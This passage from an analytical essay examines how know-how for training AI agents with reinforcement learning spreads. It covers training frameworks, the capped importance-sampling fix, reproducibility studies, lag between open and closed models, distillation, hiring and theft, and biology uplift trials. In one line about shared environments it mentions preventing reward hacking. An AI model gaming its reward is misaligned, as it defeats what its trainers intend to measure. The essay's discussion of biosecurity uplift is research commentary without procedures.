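Frameworks also pass on solutions to engineering problems that a newcomer might not anticipate. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) surveys 16 open-source libraries, including SkyRL, slime, NeMo RL and prime-rl, according to the newsletter article *Your RL Training Loop Is a Distributed Systems Problem*. In the simplest arrangement, the processors that update the model sit idle while others generate rollouts, and a single batch of long rollouts can take hours for a 32-billion-parameter model. The libraries converged on the same solution, which is to divide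 the processors into two groups, store finished rollouts in a buffer between them, and send updated parameters across without making either group wait. Anyone who installs one of these libraries gets the solution without having to think of it. TRL, the most popular library, was an exception as late as March 2026, when its asynchronous version was still an early design.

### From a blog post to a default setting

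The capped correction for training-inference mismatch has a public history, which makes it possible to time how long a fix takes to become a setting. Its full name is truncated importance sampling, and it gives each token the weight

w = min(p_train ÷ p_rollout, C)

Here p_train and p_rollout are the token's probabilities in the training engine and the inference engine, and C is the cap. Suppose C is 2 and a token has a probability of 0.40 in the training engine but 0.01 in the inference engine. Without the cap, its weight would be 40, and this one token could dominate the update. The cap lowers the weight to 2. If the two probabilities are swapped, the weight is 0.025 and the cap has no effect.

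Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) published the correction on 5 August 2025. They had found tokens with a probability of 1 in one engine and 0 in the other. They suspected vLLM, a widely used inference engine, and patched two likely causes in it, but they recommended the correction as the remedy. By 22 August their page listed five frameworks that had added it: slime, verl, OAT, SkyRL and OpenRLHF.

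TRL took a little longer. On 7 August, LeonEricsson (2025), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, opened a proposal to deal with the problem, titled *Truncated Importance Sampling to address rollout-training mismatch*. LeonEricsson wrote that people had known "for a while" that vLLM's probabilities differed from those in the training software. The blog post added evidence that the difference could damage training, and a way to correct for it.

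LeonEricsson measured the difference the same day with a small model and found it considerable. The next question was whether to add the correction or to use vLLM's probabilities throughout. In a test on school mathematics problems, runs were stable with and without the correction, so the test gave no evidence that TRL's users would benefit. vLLM also sometimes returned invalid numbers, and one improvement had to wait for an update to vLLM. The correction became part of TRL on 3 September, 29 days after the blog post. TRL now applies it by default, with a cap of 2, so people can benefit from it without knowing it exists.

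The correction in verl began with one setting, the cap, and verl's *Rollout Importance Sampling* explains how to move to a later version with six. Li (2025), in *Rollout Correction*, describes thirteen ready-made combinations, plus one that only measures the mismatch. Some reweight individual tokens and others whole rollouts, and some also discard rollouts whose probabilities differ too much. Li reports that the developers spent tens of thousands of processor-hours validating the combinations, which few newcomers could do themselves.

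Users still have to choose among the thirteen. Li recommends reweighting when the data is clean and the mismatch is moderate, and discarding when the mismatch is severe or the most heavily weighted rollouts are probably garbage. The cap for individual tokens is typically between 1.5 and 5. This advice won't help much if a user can't tell a moderate mismatch from a severe one. Users can at least measure the mismatch without correcting it, both in verl and in another framework described in SWIFT's *training inference mismatch*.

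A month is short compared with the year or so that outsiders spent training models without a good public account of the problem. Most of the delay came before anyone had a fix to package. But quick packaging spreads a partial fix as fast as a complete one. By October, at least six frameworks included the capped correction, and Qi and colleagues reported that month that runs using it still collapsed.

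### Environments, hosted training and open releases

People share environments as well as training code. *the ultimate guide to rl environments* reports more than 4,000 on Hugging Face's website, the largest collection, and several thousand more in libraries run by Prime Intellect and openreward.ai. Some frameworks can load shared environments directly. In *trl 1.0.0*, von Werra (2026) lists support for OpenEnv, Meta's open-source framework for building and running environments. In AI Engineer's *Modern Post-Training* (2026), Will Brown of Prime Intellect presents open-source software for environments, token handling and asynchronous training, meant to help companies train models on their own work.

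These collections solve the problem of getting a first environment to run, but it's less clear how many of their environments would train a capable agent. Members of the public contribute the environments, and a count includes the broken ones. Du and colleagues had to discard most of their automatically built tasks, and a public collection may well contain a similar share of unusable ones. The guide describes the remaining bottleneck as running 100,000 environments at once and keeping them "honest", which largely means preventing reward hacking.

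Hosted services remove a different obstacle, the need to know how to spread a large model over many machines. Tinker, from the company Thinking Machines Lab, runs the processors for its customers, who write the training procedure themselves. They still need to choose an algorithm, build environments and design rewards. Hugging Face notes that Tinker provides only basic operations and supports only LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

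A customer of a hosted service also depends on its operator, who can refuse to keep providing it. Dennis makes a similar point about Libya. A. Q. Khan, who ran a Pakistani network that sold nuclear technology, apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons. It's unclear who in Libya could have used it, and Dennis thinks that Libya would have been "held hostage by its supplier" for the skills it lacked. Customers of a training service can escape this dependence more easily. In August 2026, verl's developers released VeRL-Tinker, which lets people run a training procedure written for Tinker on their own processors. They have to maintain the processors and software themselves but don't have to rewrite the procedure.

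A few developers publish nearly everything about a model. DeepSWE, a coding agent, came with its training data, code and logs. Prime Intellect released its INTELLECT-3 model with the framework and environments used to train it. The Allen Institute for AI published the training data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models. Releases like these remove most of the difficulty of turning a recipe into a working run, because the reader doesn't have to guess any of the settings. Logs may be especially useful to a beginner, because they show how a normal run behaves from start to finish, which is hard to describe in words. But developers usually publish only the log of a successful run, and a beginner also needs to recognize runs that are going to fail.

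### When something goes wrong

Frameworks are much less helpful when a run fails. Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used library, says that "Training is still too often driven by vibes". People see the reward go up and a few samples improve, and convince themselves that the run is working. If it then fails, they scroll through logs, compare charts by eye and guess.

They plan to build some of the diagnosis into the software. One proposed warning would appear when the rewards within a group barely differ, and would suggest revisiting the reward function. This should help beginners, but an unsuitable parser, like the one in Du and colleagues' run, could also give every attempt the same reward, and the warning would then direct the user to the wrong part of the system. Detecting a symptom is easier to automate than listing all its possible causes. verl's developers are working on diagnosis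 too, and in July 2026 released RL-Insight, a tool that combines training measurements with information from the machines.

Even the people who write frameworks can suspect the wrong part. A developer of prime-rl, Prime Intellect's framework, started the discussion *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2* on vLLM's forum after rewards in the framework's automatic test got worse following an upgrade to vLLM. The developers suspected the code that samples tokens because vLLM had changed how it reported probabilities, which another participant confirmed. But when they moved the calculation back to its earlier position, the rewards were just as bad. The fault was in their own code for loading saved models and was unrelated to the new version of vLLM.

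They could test each idea in about six minutes on two consumer graphics cards. A user whose problem appears only after several days of training on many machines can test far fewer ideas. They found the fault by changing one thing at a time, which any careful engineer could do, but they had the advantage of knowing which parts to change and having a small test that reproduced the problem.

Software versions also cause trouble. Before that upgrade, the prime-rl developers had to keep two separate installations because their training code used a newer version of PyTorch, a common machine learning library, than vLLM did. On their project page, verl's developers tell users to avoid an entire series of vLLM releases because of bugs that can exhaust the computer's memory. verl's *Upgrading to vLLM >= 0.8* warns that upgrading vLLM can also change the versions of other packages, and provides a ready-made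 software image that avoids the problem. Each recipe in verl's collection now has a file that specifies which version of verl it needs. This protects the recipe from later changes, but users who keep to that version may miss later fixes.

TRL's maintainers found that thousands of people were using Unsloth and Axolotl, two projects built directly on TRL, so a renamed setting or a changed default could break software the maintainers had never seen. They now keep stable methods separate from experimental ones. Methods can move between the two sets, and according to Hugging Face's *TRL*, a tool for distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) has since become stable. The newest methods are often the ones users want most, but they come with the fewest guarantees. Anyscale's *open source rl libraries for llms*, which compares frameworks, advises readers to check the latest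 code and documentation because the libraries change so quickly.

A recipe leaves some choices open when the model or task is new. For example, verl contains all three algorithms that Wang and Ammanabrolu compared, and their results depended heavily on which one they used. They also conclude that frequent rewards need tuning for each algorithm. A framework makes it easy to switch algorithms and try each one, but users can't tell from it in advance which will work best.

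Open training code contains some of the knowledge needed to train at large scale. According to verl's project page, Mind Lab used the framework in December 2025 to train a trillion-parameter model with GRPO and LoRA on 64 processors. That is a small number for such a large model, though LoRA adjusts only a small share of the parameters. Hugging Face still lists more reliable training across many machines as future work for TRL. It also lists better support for mixture-of-experts models, where it considers routing and memory use critical.

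Perhaps the biggest omission is a record of what didn't work. A recipe contains the settings its developers ended up with, but seldom the ones they tried and abandoned. By Cowan and colleagues' reasoning, this is probably because a team that documents its failed runs does the work while its competitors get most of the benefit. Teams have more reason to contribute a general fix, because doing so also saves them from maintaining a private version.

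### How much is missing from the paper alone?

Before training frameworks for language models existed, Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, measured how often a reader could reproduce a paper without any of its original code. Raff used records of attempts to reproduce 255 papers, each proposing at least one new method. The attempts began between 2012 and 2017. Raff left out anything from 2018 or later because some papers take a long time to reproduce, so recent ones would have looked less reproducible than they were. A paper counted as reproduced only if independently written code confirmed at least 75 percent of its claims. That code could use standard libraries but not the authors' code, even if they had released it.

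By this test, 162 papers (63.5 percent) could be reproduced and 93 could not. *Position* (2026) notes that the rate rose to 85 percent when the original authors helped. At face value, their help cut the failure rate from 36.5 to 15 percent, so more than half of the failures came from something the authors could supply.

That is probably too strong, because authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers or remember the work better. But the result does suggest that the missing knowledge wasn't tacit in the strict sense, if authors could supply it by answering questions in writing. It resembles what Collins calls mismatched salience, or it may have been a detail that didn't fit in the paper.

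The study is a limited guide to agent training. Most of the methods were far smaller than today's, and the researcher who tried to reproduce them had a lot of practice at reproducing papers and might do better than most readers. The study also recorded only whether each attempt succeeded or failed. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020) uses the same records to examine how long reproduction takes, and notes that all the earlier studies its researchers knew of had treated reproduction as a yes-or-no outcome. Time matters more for understanding delay, since a yes-or-no measure counts a paper that takes a year to reproduce and one that takes a weekend equally as successes.

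In a more recent case, described in *DAPO*, Yu and colleagues' first attempt to match DeepSeek would have counted as a failure by Raff's test. They released their code once they had closed the gap, so later teams didn't have to repeat the work. *Position* argues that the more prominent obstacle to reproduction is that researchers often don't release their code or data. If so, much of what readers lack is secret knowledge, which one company could make public by changing its policy.

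### The knowledge or its product

A person who runs a recipe and gets the published score has a trained model, but may not know the reason for any of the settings. For many purposes this doesn't matter. A laboratory can use a PCR machine to identify a virus without knowing how to make the reaction work by hand, and a group that wants an agent for ordinary programming could follow an existing recipe without ever understanding the mismatch between engines. The second premise of the argument about delay, that the actors of concern can't easily get around their lack of know-how, is weakest for agents like this.

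Open code also differs from a PCR machine in that users can read it. A user can look up what the cap does, change it and see what happens, and may learn a good deal of the original skill that way. Black-boxing in this case leaves the knowledge available but lets people put off learning it until they need it, which may be in the middle of an expensive run.

In early 2026, for example, a fault affected people who combined TRL with Liger-Kernel, a library that makes training calculations more efficient. Liger-Kernel had no way to receive the mismatch correction, so the software silently ignored it. yukiu00 (2026) explains in *Add vLLM importance sampling ratio support for GRPO loss* that this was the main reason the gradient norm, a measure of how strongly each batch pushes on the parameters, was about 100 times larger than it was without Liger-Kernel. TRL's correction was on by default, so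 users had good reason to think it was working. To find the fault, somebody had to notice that the gradient norm was far too large and know how the correction was supposed to affect it. Liger-Kernel's maintainers accepted the fix on 9 February, and users who installed the new version no longer needed that knowledge.

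## How fast have training methods spread so far?

If missing know-how were the main obstacle for imitators, we would expect a laboratory that hired a pioneer's staff to catch up well before one that only read the pioneer's papers. We would also expect copying to take a long time even for companies with enough processors, and to speed up when somebody released working code. If computing power were the main obstacle, anyone who could afford enough of it would catch up quickly. The evidence is mostly release dates, which show how long a copy took but not why it took that long.

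### Copying GPT-3

The most detailed study of copying is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, in which Ben Cottier traced the origins of GPT-3 and eight similar models, using public sources and exchanges with about 30 experts. OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months. But the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, published in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. OPT-175B was about 2 percent less accurate than GPT-3 across 14 tests, so it only just met Cottier's standard for a replication.

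Cottier's estimates for the two projects, with 90 percent confidence intervals in brackets, are as follows:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta's final run cost about a seventh as much as OpenAI's. Meta used newer processors that could be up to six times as efficient, so better hardware may explain most of the saving. By these estimates, OpenAI spent about three times as much on experiments and failed attempts as on its final run, and Meta's ratio was about two and a half, even though it could start from GPT-3's published settings.

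Cottier ranks compute as the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3 and expertise as the second. He estimates that an average project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, though salaries don't measure how hard it is to find the right people. He thinks a core team needed at least two years of combined experience training models with billions of parameters, including debugging them.

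The 23 months are a poor measure of how long it took to learn the skill. The OPT project seems to have lasted only 78 days, including 33 days of training, and Meta took about four more months to publish. More than a year therefore passed before the project began. Meta's researchers may have spent part of that time learning from smaller models, but they may also have been working on something else. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and processors, but in Cottier's view they lacked the insight that very large language models would be so useful and that the gains from scaling up were so predictable.

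EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, also tried to replicate GPT-3 and got as far as a 20-billion-parameter model, GPT-NeoX-20B. The cloud company CoreWeave gave it free processors, but not enough to train the full model. Sid Black, one of the main contributors, first told Cottier that they probably could have done it with more processors. After reading Cottier's doubts, he put the chance at 40 to 50 percent, which suggests that even he couldn't easily tell whether the project had been stopped by a lack of compute or a lack of skill.

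### Cascades, and money in place of skill

Released code sped up copying by weeks or months. Cottier estimates that the lack of open training code delayed EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B by about two months but Meta's OPT-175B by only two weeks, probably because Meta had more resources and talent. Copying GPT-3's published settings saved EleutherAI roughly another month.

Much of the code that did exist came from Megatron-LM, which the chip company Nvidia first released in 2019, and Microsoft's DeepSpeed. Both help developers train a large model across many processors. Megatron-LM supplied a significant part of the code for OPT-175B, GPT-NeoX-20B and at least two similar models. A graduate student who had replicated GPT-3's smaller predecessor, GPT-2, said that with Megatron-LM and enough money a high school student could do it. Black was glad to have the tools but found them frustrating and slow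 to adapt.

Cottier uses the term "diffusion cascade" for the process in which the spread of datasets, tools, smaller models and details of method leads to the spread of the model itself. OpenAI never released the software it used to train GPT-3, but Nvidia's engineers worked out efficient ways to train at that scale and published them in 2021, and other developers built on their code. Meta then released its own training code and made OPT-175B's parameters available to researchers who applied for them. Each published component makes a model easier to replicate, so a developer that keeps its own model secret can only slow the spread.

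Cottier also estimates how far money can replace skill. With a compute budget of about $2 million, a team trying to replicate GPT-3 in 2022 would have needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With about $10 million, it could have done it with around four people who had two years of relevant experience between them, because the extra money would pay for failed runs, inefficient code and rented processors. If this is right, teams that lack know-how may have to spend more rather than wait longer. Both figures are rough, and Cottier warns that many of his conclusions rest on a small set of cases and on intuition. The estimates also concern a model that only learned to predict text, so the team didn't have to build environments or rewards.

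### Reasoning models

Reinforcement learning became central with reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024 and kept its training details secret. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a set of machine learning tasks, and describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model, though it hadn't fully caught up. By the same comparison, open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4, which they did with Llama-3-405B.

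Some laboratories may have been much faster. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports a rumor that Anthropic reproduced the idea behind o1 within about two weeks of its announcement. If that's true, a laboratory with experienced staff needed little more than the news that the idea worked. Epoch AI also estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its estimate for o1 is ten times higher, but it calls that figure a speculative guess.

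DeepSeek published its method with R1, and about two months later the *DAPO* team released working code. In all, it took about six months for a secret method to become a public one that outsiders could run, although only for mathematics and on a smaller model than R1.

### Coding agents

Methods for training agents took longer to spread. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that no one used R1 for economically valuable work, and contrasts it with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models from the summer of 2026 that can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. "No one" is surely an exaggeration, but R1 was mainly good at answering questions, while the two newer models can carry out long tasks with tools.

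Successive Chinese open-weight models came close to matching the agents Anthropic had released a few months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro appeared in the spring of 2026, and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 could match the agentic capabilities of models like Claude Opus 4.8, which would have put it almost level with the best closed models (those whose parameters aren't released).

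More systematic comparisons were less favorable to GLM-5.2. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested hacking ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2 across several fields. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a public index that combines many tests. The table shows which closed model GLM-5.2 roughly matched in each comparison and the gap between the two models' release dates.

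| Comparison | Closed model matched | Release date | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 3.4 |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 6.1 |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 6.7 |

The long simulated attacks are the most relevant to agents. One of them has 32 steps on a company network of about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro had matched the closed models of five months earlier on the short tasks, but in this attack it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model even when it was new. AISI's estimate that the two models are 4 to 7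 months behind therefore seems too short for V4-Pro on long tasks.

We would expect a larger gap on long tasks if agent training were harder to copy than other kinds of training. However, AISI has only a few of these simulations and treats them as weaker evidence. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it can't sustain a long plan.

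Estimates of how far a model lags depend on the tests used as well as the model. According to Signal and Syntax, CAISI put V4-Pro about eight months behind the best models across several fields, compared with AISI's estimate of five months on short hacking tasks.

The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, and Aspen Digital reports that AISI and CAISI jointly found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but significantly worse than the newest closed models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, two months after GLM-5.2. In a statement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company said that it had kept the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". Post-training is everything developers do after a model has learned to predict text, including reinforcement learning. If this is accurate, Z.ai already had the skill to improve an agent through post-training alone within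 two months, but post-training can also include learning from another model's outputs.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI has measured the lag across many more models, using an index that combines scores on many tests. By this measure, the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months from January to May 2026.

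To calculate this, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available on each day and finds the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so by score alone K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI re-estimates them many times and counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the estimates. This lenient rule gives the four-month average, whereas requiring a strictly higher score gives six months. That two-month difference is larger than the reported change from three months to four.

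Epoch AI says the true gap may be larger, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests (perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones) and closed companies don't always release their best models. For hacking ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of a 6 to 7 month gap, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. That is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two organizations use different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has grown.

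These figures give a rough upper limit on how much missing know-how delays a well-funded laboratory. Z.ai lacked some of what Anthropic's engineers knew and had far less compute, yet it matched Anthropic's earlier models on AISI's tests within 4 to 7 months. Missing know-how must account for less than the whole gap, because the difference in compute and the time needed for training also contributed. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long a new training run might take.

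The limit applies only to the fastest imitators, because Epoch AI's method considers only the best open-weight model on a given day. A dozen other laboratories could be two years behind without changing the average. The leaders are also large operations with experienced staff. One of Moonshot's earlier models, Kimi K2.5, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, nearly 20 times as many as GPT-3. Lag figures for companies like these are very weak evidence of how long ten people with a rented cluster would need to train a capable agent, or whether they could do it at all. Cottier found no publicly known model similar to GPT-3 that academics, very small companies, independent groups or state laboratories had developed on their own in the two years after GPT-3's publication.

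A small group may not need to train anything, though. It can download an open-weight agent on the day of its release, so it only has to wait until someone else publishes a good enough model. Running such models is also getting easier. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of the best models within a year.

### Distillation

Imitators can catch up without learning the original method, so a short lag doesn't prove that know-how spreads easily. In distillation, for example, they train their own model on the outputs of a model whose developer has already done the difficult part.

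DeepSeek showed how effective it can be to train a model on a stronger model's outputs. In *DAPO*, reinforcement learning brought Qwen2.5-32B to 50 percent on the AIME mathematics problems. When DeepSeek trained the same model on R1's outputs instead, it scored 72.6 percent, compared with 79.8 percent for R1, according to Epoch AI. A team that only wanted a good score could therefore avoid the difficulties with entropy and length penalties. Smaller models learn less this way, however, and a version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 percent.

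DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and alleges that MiniMax alone had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, which is a guess, that would be 100 billion tokens, or 25 times as much as DeepSeek used. These are one company's accusations against its competitors, but if they are accurate, the amount of data is large enough to matter.

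Epoch AI estimates that distillation lets a developer get close to the best models with several times less compute. It helps less with agents. Nathan Lambert, a researcher whom Epoch AI cites, points out that reasoning well in many different environments usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning. Imitators would therefore still need their own environments and working training software. A company can also stop selling access to its best model, leaving imitators with only the outputs of weaker ones.

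### Hiring

Companies behave as if people carry valuable knowledge. Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the design behind modern language models, and less than two years later, in 2026, he left Google DeepMind for OpenAI. But a company might be paying as much for a researcher's future ideas as for the methods they already know.

Meta is a better test of whether methods spread when researchers change employers. It had plenty of compute but had fallen behind with its Llama 4 models, so in the summer of 2025 it hired many researchers from its competitors. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6 from two months earlier. This is consistent with the new researchers bringing methods with them. However, Meta also reorganized its AI work and kept spending heavily, and new staff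 would take several months to train a model even if they brought no new methods.

Hiring is a weaker explanation for the progress of Chinese laboratories. Epoch AI notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay there. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. If methods spread mainly through hiring, the Chinese laboratories should be far behind, because they struggle to recruit from the leaders, but they are not. They may still benefit from gossip and from the few researchers who do return.

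### Theft and talk

Situational Awareness, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted that American laboratories would leak their key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months unless they improved their security. He expected the laboratories to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. By mid-2026 the best Chinese models were months behind the American ones, which is consistent with his prediction. But DeepSeek's published methods, distillation and independent work could have produced the same result, so the short lag is weak evidence of theft.

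The documented cases are narrower. Aschenbrenner mentions the arrest of a Chinese national who took AI code from Google in 2022 and 2023. A jury convicted the engineer in January 2026, but the stolen files were mainly about the chips and software in Google's data centers, not how to train a model. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he took confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI. It then sued OpenAI, which denied wrongdoing. Such lawsuits concern files and specific secrets, because it would be very hard to sue someone for taking their judgment to a new employer.

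Aschenbrenner also compares AI laboratories to trading firms, where employees told him that an hour's conversation could give away a firm's whole advantage. He thinks many algorithmic secrets are similar. If he is right, that knowledge is secret rather than tacit, because an hour is too short to teach a skill that takes years of practice.

### Knowing that it works

Epoch AI describes a "four minute mile" effect, named after the running record, in which one laboratory's breakthrough prompts others to attempt the same thing. In the best example, from biology, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 proved far better than earlier programs at predicting the shapes of proteins, but outsiders knew only the broad outline of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80 percent on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. Epoch AI estimates that the team used about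 half as much compute as DeepMind.

This case is unusually clean because the team published on the same day as DeepMind's full paper and so couldn't have copied the details. A small group achieved most of DeepMind's performance without contact, code or a recipe. The remaining ten-point gap may reflect the missing details, or just less compute. But the team specialized in protein structure, and a group without that background might have made no progress.

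### Compute

Compute still limits how closely imitators can follow. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI doubts that copying, distillation and new ideas together can make up for a tenfold difference. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, as Meta did with OPT-175B. If published methods included everything they needed, they could skip many of those experiments.

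Compute figures may therefore hide some differences in know-how. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, points out that DeepMind's Gopher used roughly a tenth of the compute of two later families of open models, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, to get the same score on a test of everyday reasoning. Nothing in DeepMind's paper obviously explains the difference. This is only one test, and better training data could be the reason. If DeepMind's engineers knew something the paper left out, other developers could still have matched the score without it by paying for ten times as much compute.

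## Can AI systems supply the missing know-how?

A newcomer who lacks know-how can also ask an AI system for help. Researchers have argued about this longest in biology, where they worry that a language model could fill in for the experienced colleague a would-be weapon maker doesn't have. Machine learning differs from biology because an AI agent can do the work itself, whereas a person still has to do the physical work in biology.

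### The dispute over biology

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. They questioned three models from 2024 about a difficult laboratory task involving a virus and judged the guidance accurate. According to the summary in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), they divide tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and think models might be able to put guidance on each into words. In an earlier version of their paper, Brent and McKelvey recommend better tests of what models can do, but concede that it may already be too late for such tests to help.

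Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who built a bomb in 2011 without any scientific training, using information from the internet. They claim that his chemistry was more complex than handling animal viruses. But his notes, as the summary describes them, show that he repeatedly had to solve problems that his instructions didn't cover. He seems to have needed practical skill and acquired it by himself. A single success is also weak evidence of how many people tried something similar and gave up.

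Ben Ouagrham-Gormley takes the opposite view in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She argues that instructions always leave out part of what their author knows, and that users have to adapt them to local equipment and conditions. One Soviet factory received full protocols and samples, yet needed on-site help from the original scientists and then three more years of experiments. She adds that people without a background in the field can't tell when a model's advice is wrong. She also thinks much of the knowledge belongs to teams and organizations, so no single adviser could pass it on.

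In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes biologists who say that their cells look happy, a judgment they learn to make through experience and find hard to explain. She also describes asking former weapons scientists whether terrorists could make a biological weapon. They first said it would be easy, but changed their minds when she asked them to go through the work stage by stage. Experts may forget how much they know, although asking them about each difficulty in turn may also encourage them to call the work more difficult.

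The two sides partly disagree about what counts as tacit. Brent and McKelvey define a skill as tacit only until someone can describe it, so by their definition a model that describes it well removes the barrier. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would reply that a good description doesn't give the reader the skill. To find out who is right, researchers have to watch people try to use the descriptions.

### Tests on paper and in the laboratory

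Written tests are cheaper than laboratory trials, and AI companies rely on them heavily. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) includes a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. To answer some questions, people outside the field would have to track down a paper's author or know someone who works on the subject, while other questions could be answered only by people who have tried the procedure. OpenAI tested several models, including versions of gpt-oss-120b that it had trained further to simulate what a skilled attacker could do. The table compares this test with three others in the model card.

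| Test | Format | Score of human experts | Result for the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 80% as a group; 63% at the 80th percentile | All between 63% and 80% |
| Virology troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 40% on average | All above |
| Errors in published protocols | Short answers | 54% as a group; 42% for the median expert | All below both |
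| Errors in unpublished protocols | Short answers | 36.4% at the 80th percentile | All below |

The models beat most experts when they could choose from a list of answers, but not when they had to find the fault themselves, which is closer to the work in a real laboratory. The tests also differ in other ways, so the format may not explain the whole difference. The last test used procedures that scientists had written down from their own work and that weren't available online, so it was harder to answer from reading alone. Even the experts did badly on it, which suggests that much of their skill applies to their own procedures.

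The multiple-choice test covers only part of what people mean by tacit knowledge, because its correct answers can be put into words. In Collins's terms, most of what it tests is probably relational tacit knowledge, which an outsider could get by asking the right person. A model that does well on the test may be a good substitute for that person, but the test can't show whether a novice could act on the model's answers.

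Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this directly. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave half, chosen at random, the best models available in mid-2025, with the safety filters off. The other half had only the ordinary internet. For eight weeks, both groups worked without teachers on a series of tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent).

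Too few people finished to draw much from this comparison. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 19 percent would finish without models and 40 percent with them. At the completion rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other measures looked somewhat better for the models. People who had them got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In a later analysis combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A large benefit therefore seems unlikely for those models and those users, but a modest one is quite possible.

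The trial's results are also a reason to doubt intuitions about which skills are tacit. One task was to keep human cells alive and growing, which depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. This is very close to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's example. Yet 55 percent of the people without models succeeded, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected, as did 69 percent of those with models. Participants had much more trouble assembling DNA, a task for which the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Those are errors of explicit knowledge, and newer models may make fewer of them.

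Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model. This fits Collins's category of ostensive knowledge, which people convey by showing. The trial did not test some of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's other concerns, since participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project. The results may therefore overstate what novices could do on their own, but they may also understate what novices could do with later models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

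### Agents that train models

People who train models work at a keyboard, so the difference between having a good description of a method and having the manual skill to use it hardly matters. An agent can also test its own advice by carrying it out.

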